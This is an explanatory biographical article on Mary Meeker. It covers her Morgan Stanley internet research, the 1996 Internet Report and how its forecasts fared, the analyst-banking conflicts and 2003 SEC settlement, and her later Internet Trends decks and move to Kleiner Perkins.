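# Mary Meeker: from Morgan Stanley internet analyst to founder of Bond Capital

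## How did Mary Meeker become a leading internet analyst?

Mary Meeker (born in Indiana in 1959) is an American technology investor and former stock analyst. She worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley from 1991 to 2010 and later founded the investment firm Bond Capital. She became known for long, chart-filled surveys of how people and companies use the internet. The first was *The Internet Report* (1996), which she wrote with Chris DePuy, a research associate at the bank. In 1998 the financial weekly *Barron's* called her the "Queen of the Net".

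Many of Meeker's early readers had money or a company at stake and little idea what the internet was. In Green's *BusinessWeek* profile, *Mary G. Meeker* (1999), she said that in 1995 she and Marc Andreessen, the young programmer behind the browser company Netscape, had guessed that at most 400 people "got" the internet. John Chambers, the chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, told Green that Meeker had understood it earlier than most and could explain it to business people. Chambers was not a neutral judge, since Cisco was first on Meeker's 1996 list of recommended stocks. But many people with less to gain also read her.

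### Analysts, bankers and the wall between them

Meeker was a sell-side analyst, meaning she worked for a bank and published research on companies for the bank's clients, investors such as pension funds and mutual funds. They paid for research mostly through commissions on their trades. Analysts sum up their advice on a stock in a rating, which at Morgan Stanley was "strong buy", "outperform" or "neutral". In a later defence of Meeker's work, Morgan Stanley explained that its ratings covered the next 12 to 18 months.

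The same bank also earned money from the companies. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), pays an investment bank, called the underwriter, to prepare the offering and sell the shares. This creates a conflict of interest for the bank, because the company wants a good price and friendly coverage afterwards, while the investor wants to know if the shares cost too much. Banks therefore separated their analysts from their bankers with what Wall Street called the Chinese wall.

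The separation between research and investment banking was never complete. Elkind explained in *Where Mary Meeker Went Wrong*, a May 2001 *Fortune* profile, that the bank could not underwrite an offering until its own analyst had approved it. Meeker's involvement in both research and banking later became the main complaint against her.

### From broker to Morgan Stanley

Meeker's interest in the stock market dated from high school, when she entered a stock-picking contest and her picks doubled in value. She earned a psychology degree from DePauw University in Indiana in 1981, joined Merrill Lynch as a broker in 1982, and left after two years for an MBA at Cornell, which she finished in 1986. She then entered the analyst training program at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. According to Elkind, she took the job as a step towards managing a portfolio but got hooked on research instead.

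Green dates the start of Meeker's technology coverage to 1989, while other accounts date it to 1986, the year she arrived at Salomon. Both may be right. As a junior to Michele Preston, Salomon's well-regarded computer analyst, Meeker worked on computer makers as well as companies such as Pitney Bowes and Eastman Kodak, so technology may have become her own beat in 1989, though no one seems to have said so explicitly.

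Preston left for the smaller firm Cowen in 1990 and Meeker followed. A year later a banker, Frank Quattrone, offered her a job at Morgan Stanley as senior analyst for personal computers and software. Quattrone ran the firm's technology banking, and his team had taken Apple and Cisco public. Meeker turned him down at first because she did not feel ready to work without a senior analyst above her.

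Meeker's first big report at Morgan Stanley, in 1991, covered ten software and computer stocks. She rated eight of them as buys, and most of them fell sharply in 1992. She later counted 1992 and 2000 as her two terrible years as a stock picker. The report also contained her "Ten Commandments" for investors in technology stocks, which have held up much better than her picks. The tenth was "Don't fall in love with technology companies." She advised people to buy when nobody cared about technology and to sell when everybody did, for instance when attendance at technology conferences hit a record or when your grandmother wanted shares in a hot IPO.

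In 1993 Meeker began to cover America Online (AOL), which sold dial-up access to news, e-mail and chat. It had about 300,000 subscribers and, by Green's account, many analysts doubted it. She rated it a strong buy. By September 1999 AOL had more than 20 million customers. This was her first good call on anything like the internet, although Morgan Stanley had just sold a batch of AOL's shares when she made it.

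### The Netscape offering

On August 9, 1995, Morgan Stanley underwrote the IPO of Netscape, which Andreessen had started with Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, to develop a browser for viewing web pages. Netscape gave the browser away and had no profits, but its shares soared on the first day. Meeker was on the trading floor when the price stood at 72, and a colleague asked her if it wasn't exciting. She told Green that she "almost started to cry because now I had to deal with this". She would have to explain to investors why a company with no earnings was worth that much.

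Meeker was now the analyst attached to the Netscape offering, which set off the internet boom. She later said that she had brought the company to Quattrone and told him it was a really big idea. Quattrone's allies scoffed at this when Elkind asked about it, and pointed out that Quattrone already knew Clark well. In the acknowledgments to their 1996 report, written before this dispute, Meeker and DePuy thanked the bank's technology bankers, Quattrone first, for helping them "uncover emerging companies", most recently internet ones. Acknowledgments tend to be polite, so this proves little about Netscape, but it does suggest that leads passed between analysts and bankers so freely that nobody could later say for certain whose idea a deal had been.

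### The Internet Report

She followed it up quickly, though sources differ on the date. Elkind says the report came out four months after the Netscape IPO, which would be December 1995, and the Bloomberg article quoted in DePauw University's *"Trailblazing Analyst" Mary Meeker '81 Joins Venture Capital Firm KPCB* (2010) also gives 1995. But the cover is dated February 1996, and the share prices inside are from December 29, 1995, so the finished report cannot have come out much before the new year. It also contains parts of an older draft, including a passage in which Meeker and DePuy look forward to the new users that "this Christmas" will bring. They probably wrote much of the text in late 1995 and published it in February, which would explain why some sources give the earlier year.

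DePuy had worked as an engineer and run a company's computer network before joining Morgan Stanley, and a dozen or so of the bank's other analysts contributed material on their own industries. The report's 19 chapters covered the internet's history, the size of the market, the equipment and software, and the competing companies, and ended with many pages of financial tables. Blockworks' *Friday charts* (2026), a newsletter looking back at the report thirty years later, counted 323 pages, 37 of them about websites worth a visit. Because it was ski season, the opening guide graded readers like ski slopes. Readers counted as intermediate if they could use a browser and knew their own e-mail address.

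Meeker and DePuy admitted that the report broke the rules of "Wall Street Analyst school" because it was long, contained few stock ideas, and included much that had no bearing on any investment. I suspect most people read it for the material unrelated to investing.

Nobody could count internet users directly. Network Wizards, the firm that tracked the number of connected computers, said in 1995 that "No one has any clue how many Internet users there are." Technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *AI metrics* that many measures were in use at the time and it was unclear what any of them meant. Meeker and DePuy therefore started with the chips inside personal computers (PCs), which could be counted. Based on information from Intel and its shipments, they estimated that about 196 million PCs had been sold in the previous four years, which they took to be a PC's useful life. They subtracted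 23% to account for people with two PCs, leaving roughly 150 million PC users worldwide. They estimated that 35 million of these users used e-mail and 9 million used the Web at least two or three times a month.

They then checked the 9 million figure a second way. Four large internet providers had about 18,500 business customers in September 1995, and a survey had found an average of 279 connected computers per organization. Multiplying the two gives 5.2 million users. After adding growth to December, home customers and people who connected through services like AOL, they reached 10.8 million, with some double counting. That is reasonably close to 9 million, but the check is weaker than it looks because the median organization in the survey had only about 40 connected computers, and a few giant networks pulled up the average.

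For the future they assumed that existing PC owners would connect fast, and compared the pace with Microsoft's Windows, which had gone from 3 million users to 115 million in five years. Their forecast, in millions of users worldwide, was this:

| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC users | 144 | 167 | 184 | 203 | 217 | 225 |
| E-mail users | 35 | 60 | 80 | 130 | 180 | 200 |
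| Web users | 9 | 23 | 46 | 81 | 122 | 152 |

The table also helps explain Meeker and DePuy's best-known line, that e-mail was the internet's "killer application", meaning the use that persuades people to get the technology. Andreessen had said the same in a 1994 magazine interview, which Elon University keeps in its collection of early internet predictions. Meeker and DePuy also expected browsing for information to take over as the main attraction, and in their table the Web nearly catches up with e-mail by 2000.

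They were both bullish and nervous about stocks. They recommended Cisco, Ascend and Cascade, which made network equipment, along with AOL and the finance software company Intuit. The five stocks had risen 257% on average in 1995 and traded at 59 times their expected 1996 earnings. They compared buying the equipment makers to investing in 1865 in the few companies that sold ties to all twenty new railroads, rather than betting on one of the railroads. They left out internet providers because more than 3,000 were already competing and prices seemed bound to fall. Although their own bank had just taken Netscape public, they told investors to hold off on buying it.

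They also reported that of 581 technology companies that went public between 1980 and 1994, 45% traded below their IPO price at the end of the period, and only 16 had risen tenfold.

### How the forecasts turned out

The starting figure of 9 million Web users was probably too low. Meeker and DePuy put the number in the United States at about 6 million, while Hoffman and colleagues at Vanderbilt University put it at 11.5 million in 1996 estimates that appear in the University of Houston's *The Internet Explosion*. A Nielsen survey that Meeker and DePuy listed in their own timeline of 1995 gave a figure of 17.6 million. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since Meeker and DePuy left out anyone who went online less than a couple of times a month.

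Their long-range forecast was much further off. They projected that about 7% of the world's population would be online in 2010, but the actual share was 29%, according to Blockworks, about four times as high. They had forecast 152 million users in 2000, about 2.5% of humanity. Reaching 7% ten years later would take growth of only about 12% a year, after five years at 76%. They expected that once PC owners were online, internet use would grow no faster than PC sales. They mentioned cheap terminals and wireless devices as possible extras, but put no numbers on them. By 2015 most of the growth was on smartphones and other mobile devices, as Fox News reported in *Internet then and now a lot has changed*.

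In the report's market-size chapter, they saw "a good chance" that the PC and the internet would be ubiquitous in the United States within a decade. Some pages later, they projected that somewhat under half of Americans would be online in 2010. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, and people who praise the report's foresight tend to quote the first, bolder one.

The 1996 report put e-mail users at 35 million and Web users at 9 million. The 2015 edition of Meeker's survey, as Fox News summarized it, listed 35 million internet users in 1995 and 2.8 billion in 2014. That is 80-fold growth, but measured from the 9 million Web users, growth was about 300-fold.

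The revenue forecast is harder to judge. Meeker and DePuy expected internet-related sales to rise from $15.9 billion in 1995 to $79.1 billion in 2000, but more than half of the 2000 figure was ordinary sales of computers and telecom equipment that they attributed to the internet using their own judgment. No company reports such a figure, so there is little to check it against. They did better on browsers, expecting the market to settle on Netscape and Microsoft, with neither earning much per copy. They also warned that Microsoft's free browser could become a problem for Netscape. Netscape's shares did slump under the competition, and AOL eventually bought the company.

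The 1996 report was an immediate hit. Andy Grove of Intel read it on vacation in Hawaii and, by Elkind's account, realized there that his company had to embrace the internet. Morgan Stanley had it published commercially as a book, a first for Wall Street research. Tech Monitor noted that Meeker reused the forecast of 152 million users in a follow-up report on internet advertising to estimate what that market would be worth in 2000.

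Two more events in 1996 secured Meeker's position. *Institutional Investor*, a magazine whose rankings matter a great deal to analysts, created an internet category and ranked her first. On Easter Sunday, Quattrone left for a rival, Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, with his top deputies. He tried to take Meeker along, but Morgan Stanley made her a generous counter-offer and she stayed. A friend of hers told Elkind that Meeker knew the bank had lost the people who built its technology business and needed a new star.

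## Did her research mislead investors in the dot-com boom?

Investors who followed Meeker's ratings near the top of the boom lost most of their money, because she kept rating the stocks "outperform" while their prices collapsed. She was more candid in her longer reports, where she warned repeatedly that most internet stocks would end badly. Much of the difference between her ratings and her reports comes from the second job she took on after Quattrone left in 1996.

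### How research won banking business

After Quattrone left, Meeker became Morgan Stanley's main dealmaker for internet companies while still covering them as an analyst. A rival banker told Elkind that she brought in Morgan Stanley's bankers almost "as a sort of execution team". Meeker replied that the bankers were great and that she was part of a team.

Her work on a deal began long before the company sold any shares. Venture capitalists such as John Doerr showed her promising startups early, and she visited them to decide which ones Morgan Stanley should take public. Rival banks then pitched to the company in a "bake-off". According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 *Complaint* against Morgan Stanley, the bank's analysts wrote parts of the pitch and almost always attended. The bank typically promised that its analyst would cover the stock if it won the deal. One pitch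 promised coverage on the 26th day after the offering, the earliest an underwriter's analyst could publish. If the bank won, the analyst helped sell the shares to big investors, briefed the bank's sales force, and then started publishing research on the company.

At the end of the year, analysts graded their own contribution to each deal from 1 to 5, and the bankers gave their views too. The manager who set analysts' pay checked his proposals against a nine-part score. Banking revenue counted for 33% of the score, while two measures of stock picking together counted for 9%.

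Meeker was very good at winning deals, mostly because companies wanted her name. Todd Wagner, who ran Broadcast.com, told Elkind that his company chose Morgan Stanley in 1998 because "we'd get Mary Meeker and we'd get a lot of attention". The software company Ariba would not give the bank its IPO unless her name was on the research, so she signed it, although her colleague Chuck Phillips did most of the work.

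Investors could have known some of this. The 1996 report by Meeker and DePuy included a notice that the bank might seek banking business from the companies in it. But readers couldn't tell from a standard notice like that how much an analyst's pay depended on such business.

### The eBay case

In May 1998 Morgan Stanley pitched for the IPO of the auction site eBay. An eBay director told Elkind that Meeker was on her pager a lot during the meeting, and that the board worried it might not get enough of her attention. The board chose Goldman Sachs.

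Meeker then "flipped into overdrive", as she put it. She apologized to Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, and in July gave her a draft of a glowing research report on the company over dinner at Boston's airport. Whitman felt honor-bound to stay with Goldman. When eBay went public a few months later, the rules barred Goldman's analyst from publishing for 25 days, but Meeker was free to publish because her bank had no part in the offering. She released her report on the first day of trading with an "outperform" rating, and immediately became the most visible analyst on the stock.

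Seven months later, eBay held a second share offering, worth $1.1 billion, and made Goldman split the business with Morgan Stanley. The SEC counted two eBay deals for Morgan Stanley, in 1999 and 2001, with total fees of about $13.8 million. The SEC did not name the analyst, but its account of the eBay episode matches Elkind's account of Meeker. It also said the analyst never started coverage of any other company on its first day of trading. In a self-evaluation for 2000, the analyst wrote that the thing to do after missing a good IPO was to "work like crazy" for a place in the next deal, and gave eBay as an example.

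The report was therefore a pitch to eBay as well as advice to investors, though that does not make it bad advice. *Thoughts on Our Investment Approach*, a note Meeker wrote for clients in May 2001, after the crash, put eBay's market value at $15.1 billion, up from $725 million at the start. When Whitman ran for governor of California in 2010, her spokesman said that analysts who had rated eBay "outperform" in 1998 "got it right". The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators cited a Meg Whitman meeting in lawsuit against Wall Street firms* quotes him and also Mercer Bullard, a law professor and former SEC attorney, who called the arrangement "clearly unethical" because everyone in it knew what the analyst hoped to get.

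Both men may be right. The stock did well, but readers in 1998 could not tell whether Meeker would have published an unfavorable report on a company she was courting, so they could not know how much weight to give a favorable one.

### Valuing companies without profits

Analysts usually judge a share price by comparing it with the company's earnings, and most internet companies had none. For Netscape, Meeker used a measure she called "discounted terminal valuation", which relied on estimates of growth and profit margins five years ahead. An analyst using this kind of measure estimates what the company will be worth once it makes money, then lowers that figure because investors have to wait for that value and may never get it.

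Take an invented company that an analyst expects to have revenue of $500 million in year five. With a 20% profit margin, it would earn $100 million. If investors then pay 25 times earnings, the company would be worth $2.5 billion. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year divides that by 1.3 five times, once for each year of waiting:

$500 million × 0.20 × 25 ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ $673 million today

If revenue and margin are both half as large, earnings are only $25 million, and the value today is about $168 million, a quarter as much. With the original estimates but a discount rate of 20% instead of 30%, the value rises to about $1 billion. An analyst could justify almost any price with correct arithmetic, because a company a few years old had too little history for anyone to rule out any of these inputs.

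When Meeker began covering Amazon in 1997, she admitted that its valuation gave her "heartburn of a gargantuan proportion", but answered that this was a bull market. As the boom went on, she relied more on counts of users and page views. In July 1998 she wrote that Yahoo's 40 million "unique sets of eyeballs" should in time be worth more than its market value of $10 billion, or $250 per user. Four months later she listed five "key financial highlights" of Yahoo's latest quarter and put a 25% rise in page views first, ahead of revenue.

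Meeker correctly predicted that Yahoo's audience would grow enormously and that the company would be worth more than $10 billion. In a talk covered in Stanford Business School's *Influential Internet Analyst Mary Meeker Defends Internet's Future Despite Downturn* (2001), she said that Yahoo had 190 million visitors a month. Her client note from the same month valued the company at $12.6 billion, or about $66 per visitor. But if the 1998 and 2001 user counts are comparable, each user was worth about a quarter of what the market had paid in 1998.

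The idea that ordinary earnings were a poor guide had some merit. Keating, Lys and Magee (2003), in *The Internet Downturn*, studied internet share prices in the spring of 2000 and found that net income explained them no better than the new measures. When they split earnings into gross profit, marketing, research and other costs, the financial figures explained prices significantly better. Analysts who wanted to look past the losses could have learned more from the companies' accounts than from their page views.

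### The rush of 1999

Until 1999 Meeker was choosy. A former Morgan Stanley banker told Elkind that she would "torture" companies with questions before agreeing to take them public. She turned down the online grocer Webvan and the women's site iVillage, and both soared after their IPOs. The number of internet IPOs jumped from 42 in 1998 to 294 in 1999, and Morgan Stanley risked falling behind its rivals. By Elkind's account, she lowered her standards and took on weaker companies, including HomeGrocer, Women.com and Ask Jeeves. "We couldn't not be in that game," she told him.

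Morgan Stanley did 27 internet IPOs in 1999, more than in the previous four years combined, though still less than 10% of the total. Meeker's pay rose from a reported $6 million to $15 million. At the peak she followed 30 companies, twice the normal load, and junior analysts did much of the research.

Meeker's coverage of the consulting firm Scient shows the pressure on her ratings. Morgan Stanley took Scient public in May 1999 at $20 a share. By the time the bank's analysts could publish, the price was almost $40, and Meeker and her co-analyst rated the stock "neutral" because they thought it was too expensive. Three months later they raised the rating to "outperform", even though the price had risen to $63. Meeker told Elkind that the market had been calling her an idiot.

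Some people objected before the crash. *Not Com*, a 2000 column in MIT Technology Review, called Meeker's pay obscene and pointed out that she had reportedly never put a "sell" on an e-commerce stock. That was normal at Morgan Stanley. The SEC found that the bank gave its fourth rating, "underperform", to at most three of the 1,033 stocks it covered in 1999. The columnist also expected Meeker to leave for an internet company before anyone could test her predictions, but she stayed at the bank for another ten years.

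### Ratings in the crash

The Nasdaq index peaked on March 10, 2000. By November, 280 internet stocks had lost $1.755 trillion from their highs, according to *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (Kleinbard, 2000), so the losses extended well beyond Meeker's picks. But she barely changed her ratings. In May 2001 she still rated 13 of the 15 stocks she covered "strong buy" or "outperform". She had never downgraded Priceline, Yahoo or Amazon, though Priceline had fallen from $162 to $4, Yahoo from $237 to $19.50 and Amazon from $106 to $15.

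In December 2000, Gretchen Morgenson of the *New York Times* had asked Morgan Stanley whether Meeker's ratings had anything to do with the bank's client relationships. Meeker's internet stocks were down 83% on average, but she still rated all of them "outperform", and most of the companies were banking clients. Elkind thought that by then Meeker was so much a part of the internet business that she could no longer judge it. Meeker denied protecting the bank's fees, but said she felt protective of companies she had taken public, and that being "really aggressive on the downside" could be devastating for them.

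She also defended her record. Throughout the boom she had warned that about 70% of internet companies would end up below their IPO price, and she told Battelle (2004), in *June Column*, that the figure was 73% in March 2004. This was an excellent forecast, but investors could do little with it because she never said which companies would make up the 70%, and her ratings implied that almost none of those she covered would be among them.

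She also said that she had turned down most deals. She told Battelle that she was lead analyst on only seven of the 449 internet companies that went public in 1999 and 2000. That count is narrow, since the analyst in the SEC's complaint listed 40 banking transactions for 1999 alone, though not all of them were IPOs.

Her largest claim was that her picks at Morgan Stanley had created nearly $700 billion in wealth. By Elkind's count, 88% of this came from Microsoft, Dell, Compaq and AOL Time Warner. The first three were computer stocks on which she had not been an important voice for years. Her client note includes figures for the e-commerce companies she covered, in millions of dollars of market value:

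| | At IPO or start of coverage | May 2001, or when sold |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | 725 | 15,138 |
| Amazon | 942 | 6,037 |
| Expedia | 532 | 1,439 |
| Priceline | 2,272 | 1,243 |
| HomeGrocer | 1,488 | 519 |
| drugstore.com | 936 | 77 |

Meeker reported that the six companies had risen 202% in value, after allowing for new money they had raised. All of the net gain came from eBay and Amazon. The other four, which Morgan Stanley took public, together lost more than a third of their starting value. One would expect this pattern if the banking work had spoiled her judgment, but six companies are too few to prove that it did, and the bank's four came later in the boom, when prices were higher.

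Her best excuse was that nobody could time the market. She wrote that prices had looked extreme since 1996 and that investors who bet against them had four painful years. But an analyst can say that a stock is too expensive without knowing when it will fall, and a "neutral" rating was available for that purpose. By 2004 she more or less accepted this, and told Battelle, "I am not happy that I did not downgrade the stocks back then."

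### Lawsuits and the 2003 settlement

Amazon and eBay shareholders sued Meeker and Morgan Stanley in August 2001, accusing her of issuing overly positive research to win fees. Investment Executive's *Court dismisses claims against Morgan Stanley* (2001) reported that Judge Milton Pollack had dismissed all eight claims by October. According to the bank, he objected to how the lawyers had written the suits, which he called "gross and unrestrained", so the court never tested the research.

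Regulators had more success. On April 28, 2003, the SEC, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer and other authorities completed a settlement with ten banks. The SEC alleged that Morgan Stanley had let banking interests influence its analysts, and that it had passed $2.7 million in underwriting fees to about 25 other banks for research on its clients without making sure that investors knew. It also accused the bank of failing to supervise senior analysts or review their ratings. As evidence, it listed 13 stocks that four analysts had kept at "outperform" while prices fell by more than 74%. Meeker was recommending six of the 13, including Priceline, in May 2001.

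The most damaging passages concern one analyst, again unnamed but almost certainly Meeker. In 1999 this analyst was the bank's highest paid, and ranked first in banking revenue, with about $143 million, but only 11th on the nine-part score. A supervisor wrote that year that the analyst needed to give investors more attention. In 2000 the analyst ranked 70th out of 111 in stock picking, helped bring in about $425 million of banking revenue, and received a raise of about $8.7 million.

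In the self-evaluation, the analyst described their "highest and best use" as helping the bank "win the best Internet IPO mandates". In her client note, Meeker wrote that her "highest and best use as an analyst" was to discover new businesses early and develop frameworks for how industries might evolve. If Meeker wrote both, as seems very likely, she described her job differently to her bosses and her clients.

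Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2003), it agreed to give up $25 million in proceeds, pay $25 million in penalties and spend $75 million on independent research for its clients. The total was $125 million, compared with $200 million for Merrill Lynch and $400 million for Salomon Smith Barney, according to the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). The SEC (2003) alleged fraudulent research only at Merrill Lynch, Salomon Smith Barney and Credit Suisse First Boston. Philip Purcell, who ran Morgan Stanley, then told a conference that he saw nothing in the settlement to concern ordinary investors. Investment Executive's *Morgan Stanley remarks draw criticism by SEC* (2003) reported that the SEC's chairman accused him of "a troubling lack of contrition".

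Regulators barred two star analysts from the industry, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon, according to CNN Money's *Wall St. deal is finalized* (2003). They did not charge Meeker. PBS NewsHour's *Regulators Finalize $1.4 Billion Settlement Against Wall St. Firms* (2003) reported Spitzer's statement that the settlement left open later cases against individuals, so Battelle went too far in writing that it had cleared her. The regulators' evidence was also incomplete. The SEC later charged Morgan Stanley with failing to hand over e-mails, and Finextra's *SEC charges Morgan Stanley 15m for e-mail production failures* quoted an SEC official as saying that the failures had "prejudiced two major investigations", including the one into research.

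The e-mails that became public supported Meeker's defense. Techdirt's *Inside View Of Analysts Is Not A Pretty Picture* (2003) relayed the news site SF Gate's finding that Meeker, unlike some other analysts, believed in what she recommended.

An earlier episode with AOL complicates this. In the fall of 1996 AOL was losing money heavily, and Meeker rated it a "strong buy". A Denver fund manager with millions of dollars in the stock told Elkind that she had privately advised him not to "mess around" with it. Meeker acknowledged to Elkind that she had lost confidence, that the bank's sales force knew it, and that a couple of salesmen had talked her out of lowering the rating. AOL recovered, and she later described sticking with it as one of her best calls. But in 1996 a client who could get her on the phone received different advice from one who read her report, which is hard to describe as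 anything but misleading.

The settlement banned much of how she had worked. Morgan Stanley could no longer take analysts to pitches or tie their pay to banking revenue. In its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions, subject to court approval, partly because a 2015 industry rule now covers the same conflicts.

### Did the stocks come back?

Meeker told Elkind in 2001 that within two to three years the leading names on her list would together be worth more than at the height of the bubble. In her client note, she valued her recommended stocks at $1,045 billion at the peak and $485 billion at the low in April 2001. She thought they could pass that peak within 12 to 24 months if the wider market was reasonably healthy.

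By figures Meeker gave Battelle in 2004, the internet leaders eBay, Yahoo Japan, Yahoo and Amazon were still worth only about $155 billion combined, against $220 billion at their peaks. That comparison is generous because it covers the four largest survivors and leaves out AOL Time Warner, which was on her 2001 list. By Battelle's account, AOL lost $150 billion in market value after the merger.

People who bought near the bottom did very well. The same four companies had been worth only about $16 billion at their lows, and Meeker's picks rose 78% in 2003. She told Battelle that over 11 years her positively rated stocks had gained 50% a year on average, including a 53% loss in 2000. Simple averages overstate the returns on stocks that swing this much. A 53% loss and a 78% gain average out to a 12.5% annual gain, but an investor who had both would have lost 16% overall.

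Her optimism about the leading internet companies was partly justified in the long run. Amazon passed its 1999 high in 2009 and eventually became worth more than all the companies on her list combined had been at the peak, but Yahoo never returned to its old price. Amazon's recovery was little use to investors who had bought in early 2000 on a rating meant to cover the next 12 to 18 months.

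## What were the Internet Trends decks, and how did she become a venture investor?

Internet Trends was Meeker's yearly survey of internet data. In its later form, it was a huge slide deck that she presented rapidly on a conference stage. She last presented it in 2019. By then she had been a venture investor for eight years, and her firm owned stakes in some of the companies she praised in her decks.

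### Recovery at Morgan Stanley

Morgan Stanley was one of two lead underwriters when Google went public in August 2004, sixteen months after the research settlement, and Meeker was the bank's analyst on the stock. In *How the Kleiner Perkins Empire Fell*, Marinova (2019) credits her enthusiasm for Google with helping the bank win the job. If so, it helped through her reputation, since the settlement kept analysts out of pitches. At the IPO price, Google was worth about $23 billion. In her last deck, Meeker put its parent company, Alphabet, at $741 billion.

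She also had standing inside the bank. In April 2005 she and three colleagues wrote to its two presidents about the damage to its culture under Philip Purcell, and by the end of June Purcell had lost his job.

In December 2009 Meeker's team published *The Mobile Internet Report*, with 424 pages of text and 751 slides. Sellers (2009) wrote in *Power Point* that it was the team's most ambitious work since 1995. The team argued that the mobile internet was the fifth computing cycle in 50 years, and that the winners of each cycle often ended up worth more than the winners of the last. They thought Apple, Google, Amazon, Intel and Cisco, among others, were well placed. Ten years later Apple, Google and Amazon were among the four most valuable companies in the world, while Intel, which largely missed the market for phone chips, was not in the top 30.

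The report's best-known forecast, which Morgan Stanley (2009) repeated in its press release, was that within five years more people "may" go online with mobile devices than with desktop computers. This is hard to check because many people use both, but web traffic is easier to measure. StatCounter, which tracks it, put the mobile share at 1% in December 2009 and 10% in May 2012. Phones and tablets together passed desktops in October 2016, almost two years after Meeker's deadline.

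But traffic lags behind users, since people with both devices did most of their browsing on the computer. At the end of 2011, smartphone subscriptions totaled 953 million, or 42% of the number of internet users, while phones still carried less than a tenth of the traffic. Mobile users therefore probably outnumbered desktop users well before 2016, and Meeker's forecast, which she hedged with the word "may," was either right or slightly early.

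### How the decks worked

Meeker's reports changed in both format and title between 1995 and 2019, though people often say she published Internet Trends every year in that period, and Fortune (2024) applies the name to her 1995 work. After the 1996 report, she and her colleagues wrote long studies of online advertising, e-commerce, search and the internet in China. By 2001 she was giving slide presentations on technology trends, and from the mid-2000s she gave a market overview each autumn at the Web 2.0 conference in San Francisco. Battelle (2011), in *Help Me Interview Mary Meeker of KPCB*, recalled that she got through more than 70 slides in about ten minutes in 2010. She later moved to a spring technology conference called D, and then to its successor, Code.

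In May 2012 she reportedly showed 99 slides in about 19 minutes. The version she posted online, Meeker's *Internet Trends* (2012), has 112. She began with counts of people, much as her first chart in the 1990s, Evans notes, showed the number of computers connected to the internet. Most of the figures came from other organizations, such as the United Nations, StatCounter and the research firm Gartner. She gave a growth rate for nearly every total, such as 2.3 billion internet users, up 8%, and 1.1 billion subscribers to fast "3G" mobile service, up 37%.

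She then compared new products with older ones at the same age. The iPad had sold about three times as many units in its first eight quarters as the iPhone had in its first eight. This kind of chart can mislead, because millions of people already owned an iPhone and knew how to use it when the iPad went on sale. Yearly iPad sales peaked in 2013, and the iPhone remained by far the bigger product. Meeker also showed how Viddy, a video-sharing app, had gained 17 million users in a week after Facebook began to feature it, but the app shut down in 2014.

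The longest part of the deck was about the "re-imagination of nearly everything". On about 50 slides, Meeker set an old way of doing something beside a new one. She paired a line of people waiting for a taxi with Uber, a cash register with the payments company Square, and a thermostat dial with Nest. She put the market for all this at $36 trillion, the combined value of 3,000 of the world's public companies. A market that includes every industry is too broad to be much use to an investor, but the pairs were easy to remember and many were right.

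She ended by asking whether technology was in a bubble. Four of the five recent internet IPOs she listed, including Facebook's, were trading below their offer prices. She also repeated an old Morgan Stanley finding that about 2% of the 1,720 US technology companies that went public between 1980 and 2002 had created nearly all the net wealth.

The deck also had a section on government finances drawn from *USA Inc.*, a nonpartisan February 2011 report in which Meeker examined the US government as if it were a business. In the deck she pointed to the largest peacetime gap between revenue and spending in the country's history.

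### Testing the mobile advertising forecast

Meeker's most useful chart compared how Americans divided their media time with how advertisers divided their money. In 2011 mobile devices took 10% of the time and received 1% of the money. She argued that advertisers would follow the audience, as they had on the desktop, and that the internet and mobile would gain more than $20 billion a year in the United States if their share of the money matched their share of the time. In Meeker (2019), in *Internet Trends 2019*, she ran the same comparison for 2018:

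| | Time, 2011 | Ad money, 2011 | Time, 2018 | Ad money, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 7% | 25% | 3% | 7% |
| Radio | 15% | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Television | 43% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| Desktop internet | 26% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Mobile | 10% | 1% | 33% | 33% |

This forecast held. The mobile gap closed completely, even though mobile's share of people's time more than tripled in the meantime.

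Meeker was wrong about how soon mobile users would bring in more money than desktop users. In 2012 the companies she looked at earned between 1.7 and 5 times as much from a desktop user as from a mobile user. She wrote that in the United States mobile could overtake desktop on this kind of measure within one to three years, or by mid-2015 at the latest. One way to test this is to divide each medium's share of ad spending by its share of time spent. In 2011 this ratio was 0.85 for desktop and 0.1 for mobile. By 2018 it was 1 for both, so mobile had caught up after more than six years but had not overtaken desktop. The test leaves out what people spend inside apps, which would help her case. But even total mobile advertising revenue, which benefited from the extra hours people spent on mobile, passed desktop only in 2016, according to figures from her 2017 deck in Fortune (2017).

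Her mistake came from relying on Japan, which she had called a roadmap for other countries in the 2009 report. She cited two companies there, GREE and CyberAgent, whose mobile revenue per user had risen very fast. Both made mobile games, and there was little reason to expect revenue per user to rise the same way for news sites or search engines.

### The last deck

By June 2019 growth had slowed. Meeker reported that 3.8 billion people, 51% of the world's population, were online. The number of users had grown 6% in a year and smartphone shipments had fallen 4%. She wrote that new growth is harder to find once a market reaches the mainstream, and warned that some companies might be paying unsustainable amounts to win customers.

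Growth of 6% is not far below the 8% she had called "robust" in 2012. Smartphone adoption had changed more. In 2012 only about 16% of mobile users had a smartphone, so she could promise years of easy growth as the rest upgraded, but by 2019 most of that upgrading had happened. She covered other subjects instead, including health care, education, immigration and online work. Hillhouse Capital, an investment firm with large holdings in Chinese technology companies, supplied the section on China.

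### Joining Kleiner Perkins

Kleiner Perkins announced on November 29, 2010 that Meeker would join as a partner. The firm had been an early investor in Netscape, Amazon and Google, and John Doerr, its leading partner, had been showing her startups since the 1990s. But Marinova found that between 2004 and 2009 the firm had put $630 million into 54 clean-energy companies, with poor results, and had missed the early rounds at Facebook. In 2010 Doerr raised a $1 billion growth fund and wanted Meeker to run it.

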